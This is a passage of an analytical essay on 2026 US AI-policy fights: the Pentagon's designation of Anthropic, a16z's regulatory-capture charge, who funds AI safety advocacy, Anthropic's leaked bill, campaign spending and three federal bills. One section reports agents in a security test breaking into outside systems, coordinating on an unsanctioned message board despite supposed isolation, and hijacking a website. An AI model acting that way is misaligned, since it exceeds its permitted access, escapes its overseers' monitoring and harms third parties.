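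Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He didn't cite any attempt to stop it, and the government didn't dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Hoffman wrote that Amodei and others want to keep "one hand on the off switch". But according to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down once the military has deployed it. The government's lawyers instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivery. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

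### Where the law has not caught up

A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei excluded domestic surveillance partly because, as Anthropic put it in the negotiations, AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that lawmakers never considered. Suppose the law lets an agency collect certain records about ordinary people. When analysts had to read the records themselves, the agency could not afford to examine most people. A language model could read all the records and compile a profile of everyone, even though no legislator had voted for that.

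Ulevitch's appeal to elected leaders is weaker when the executive branch makes the choice without the legislature. Hegseth's rule on "any lawful use" was a departmental memorandum, not an act of Congress. Ulevitch's example of licence-plate readers suits his argument better, since residents can see the cameras and vote out the council that bought them, but they can't see what a model does on a classified network.

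But a gap in the law doesn't give a company a mandate to fill it. Amodei seems to accept this, since in a 28 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) he called on Congress to set formal limits. Until Congress acts, a contract term that the government is free to decline seems a fairly modest stopgap.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Anthropic thought current models would make mistakes that endangered soldiers and civilians. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not trying to second-guess how the Pentagon conducted operations. A manufacturer is usually well placed to know where its product fails. The Pentagon could reply that it does its own testing and that accepting risk in war is its job. If so, a warning from Anthropic would be as good as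 a ban.

Ulevitch's argument is stronger against the surveillance exclusion, because Anthropic also defended that exclusion as a matter of fundamental rights, and elected representatives have a better claim than a company to settle questions about rights. A statute would settle this one, and it would regulate how AI is used, which is the kind of rule a16z's policy staff prefer.

### Punishing a supplier for its terms

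Some of the strongest criticism of the Pentagon came from people who accepted that it could refuse Anthropic's terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the department was free to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Judge Lin took this to mean covert acts, but Anthropic had disagreed publicly. In a four-page memo that was the government's entire written rationale, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

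The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe this, because the department had recorded no such risk during the two years the exclusions were in force. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for telling contractors to drop all business with Anthropic.

Reason (2026) quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the designation "the most damaging policy move" he had ever seen the US government attempt. The trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which had both opposed SB 1047, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. Opposing AI regulation therefore didn't require siding with the Pentagon, and some opponents may have seen the designation as another case of government overreach.

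The financial damage is uncertain. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Lin gave this growth little weight because she had suspended the measures in March.

Others agreed with the Pentagon's principle but objected to its method. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that the government had real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed. The D.C. Circuit has since rejected that conclusion for one of the two statutes. Stratechery was more critical of Anthropic, calling its concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable".

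The Pentagon could have fully met Ulevitch's objection by just ending the contract, since no executive would then have had any say over a military command. The government answered that Claude could still reach military systems through other contractors. Lin noted that Michael's memo never raised this and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover it, but the D.C. Circuit majority counted contractors' use of Claude as part of the risk. That risk justifies, at most, keeping Claude out of all military systems, not ordering defence contractors to stop using it in unrelated civilian work. None of the remarks Hoffman quotes from Ulevitch defends that order or the designation.

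## The charge that AI safety advocates serve regulatory capture

Hegseth's jibe about effective altruism echoed an argument that Ulevitch's colleagues had been making for almost three years. Andreessen set it out in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle and illustrated them with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and shut out startups and open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually win. He also suspected that some of the Baptists were bootleggers themselves, because universities, think tanks and activist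 groups pay them to attack AI.

Opponents of SB 1047 looked into its backers. One sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism. The news site Pirate Wires reported that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models and might have gained from compulsory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

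In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups. Amodei answered a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Anthropic had praised SB 53's exemptions for startups and smaller companies when it endorsed the bill.

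### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he was leaving Anthropic. The thread received more than 173 million views. Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed finding ways to "pace" the development of frontier models. A wave of attacks on AI safety advocates followed almost immediately.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Every line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with a16z, the White House, the All-In podcast and industry-funded political groups. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective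 altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston suspects a coordinated campaign. The timing is weak evidence for that, because a thread with so many readers would have drawn hostile replies anyway. He also found people with no known industry ties making the same attacks, including a few on the left. He has better evidence that people connected with a16z took part than that anyone directed them. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

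### Three claims in one

The charge combines three claims: that the danger is exaggerated, that its advocates are paid or organised to exaggerate it, and that the rules they want would entrench large companies. The behaviour of AI systems is evidence about the danger, and grant records and people's careers are evidence about motive. Judging whether a rule would entrench large companies requires reading it and working out who would bear its costs.

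A rule can entrench large companies even if the danger it addresses is real. Medicines can kill people, and the trials that regulators require to prevent this are so expensive that small drug companies often sell themselves to large ones. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a similar position on AI. He calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

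### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Alexander replies to the charge by citing Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to get more priority.

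This is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to companies or professional campaigners. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since people who are good at building AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting how those systems will affect civilisation. Someone who gives a 10% chance can also think that things will probably go well.

The agent break-ins of 2026 are more direct evidence. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Irwin reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that OpenAI agents had also hacked a German website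 in May and turned it into their own message board.

Models have now attacked outside systems without a malicious user, which is part of what Midha called science fiction in 2024. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called the rogue agents "science fiction come to life" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). These break-ins are still a long way from human extinction, and someone can accept every detail of them and think the doomers are wrong.

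The break-ins also count against the theory that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. According to Reuters, which Irwin quotes, OpenAI officials knew about the German incident for weeks and "kept it under wraps". A company that wanted the public to fear its models would be unlikely to hide such an incident.

### Who pays for the warnings

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has funded a large part of the AI safety field. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he has funded both groups that call for AI rules and a company that those rules would cover. Critics are almost certainly right that his money has increased the number of people who can work on AI risk full time, and how often legislators hear from them.

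But paying people who already hold a view is different from paying people to adopt it. Alexander's best evidence on this point is that many of the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

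Others have risked or given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions.

All this answers Andreessen's suspicion that the Baptists are motivated by money, but not his main argument, which assumes that most of them are sincere. Amodei's sincerity in 2013 also doesn't guarantee that he would support rules against his company's interests in 2026.

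The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047 with the help of EA-linked grants, has since publicly criticised Anthropic. On 18 November 2026 it organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", saying that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then going public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. An organisation trying to protect Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish such a statement at that time.

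### Whether the rules would entrench large companies

The claim about entrenchment is the strongest, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 million and 0.004% for one that brings in $50 billion.

Legislators know this and usually exempt small companies, as California did with SB 53's revenue test. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from the summer of 2026, exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

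With exemptions like these, the most exposed companies are those that have begun to sell frontier models they trained themselves, since they pass the revenue threshold at about the time they start to challenge the leaders. Audits may also reveal the secrets a young company most needs to protect. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice making that objection to the FRONTIER Act's auditing rules.

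The companies' calls to slow down gave critics a new reason for suspicion, because the leading companies may gain if everyone has to stop where they are. Whether they would gain depends on the kind of limit. A legal cap on how capable any model could be would let others catch up, while a cap on how fast each company could improve would preserve the leaders' advantage.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

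On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

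The judge would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another of SB 1047's sponsors, noticed that the draft didn't require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model, and said this made him "viscerally angry". The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

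The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Quartz (2026) reported that as recently as June the company had wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

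This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic tries to shape regulation to suit itself. But it doesn't fit Sacks's allegation that Anthropic was promoting burdensome rules that would hurt startups, because this draft would have made the rules lighter for everyone, including Anthropic. Regulatory capture can take that form too, since a company may prefer a weak regulator to a strong one that keeps out its rivals. In this case, though, the loudest objections came from the safety advocates who supposedly serve the company's interests.

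### a16z's own money

Critics make a similar charge against a16z. Leading the Future, the network of political committees the firm helped launch in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, together about two-thirds of the total. Almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The whole network, which includes groups that don't have to name their donors, said in April that it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

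The firm and its founders gave more than $115 million to federal politics over the election cycle, including their crypto donations. That was more than George Soros or Elon Musk gave, according to New York Times figures that the Latin Times repeats.

The network's largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*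 that Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

Anthropic's side also spends money on politics, so it can hardly object to political spending in itself. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In the Bores race, supporters of stricter AI rules spent nearly twice as much as opponents.

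a16z did not answer Johnston when he asked for comment on his January article about its investments. Its general defence goes back to *Politics and the Future*, a post from December 2023 in which Horowitz promised to back candidates of either party who supported technology and to oppose those who would choke it off. His reason was much the same as the one he later gave Ulevitch, that startups lack political power of their own. The firm also objects to state laws because a small company can't keep track of dozens of different rules.

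The complaint about state laws is reasonable, but it supports a strict national law as much as a light one. The claim to speak for startups is harder to accept because a third of the committee's early money came from the president of OpenAI and his wife. a16z argues that regulation benefits large companies like OpenAI, which supported licensing in 2023. If OpenAI's president now pays to keep rules light, either he has misjudged his company's interests or OpenAI no longer expects to gain much from strict rules.

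### The federal bills of December 2026

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December Congress had three proposals that were more ambitious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

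Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce full licensing for the release of advanced models, with independent organisations doing the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also use independent evaluators, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm outsiders.

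Andreessen's argument applies most directly to Schiff's MONITOR Act. A company with many products and a large cash reserve can wait for a regulator, while a startup may run out of money before it gets an answer. An official who grants approvals is also worth lobbying, and large companies can afford more lobbyists. Schiff wrote in September that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation", which is more or less what Andreessen had warned about. But Schiff's bill goes well beyond what at least one of those companies had in mind. Anthropic's own draft would have made the government go to court to stop a model, while his makes the developer wait for permission.

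Approval before release would also be a smaller change now than in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, three months after Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

The SAFE AI Act would go further than licensing by letting a federal AI centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other resources go into developing them. Setting the same rate for every company would preserve the leaders' advantage, but restraining only the most capable models could let smaller rivals gain ground.

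All three bills regulate the development or release of models, which a16z's policy staff want the law to leave alone. None provides the national override that Leading the Future was set up to win. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.
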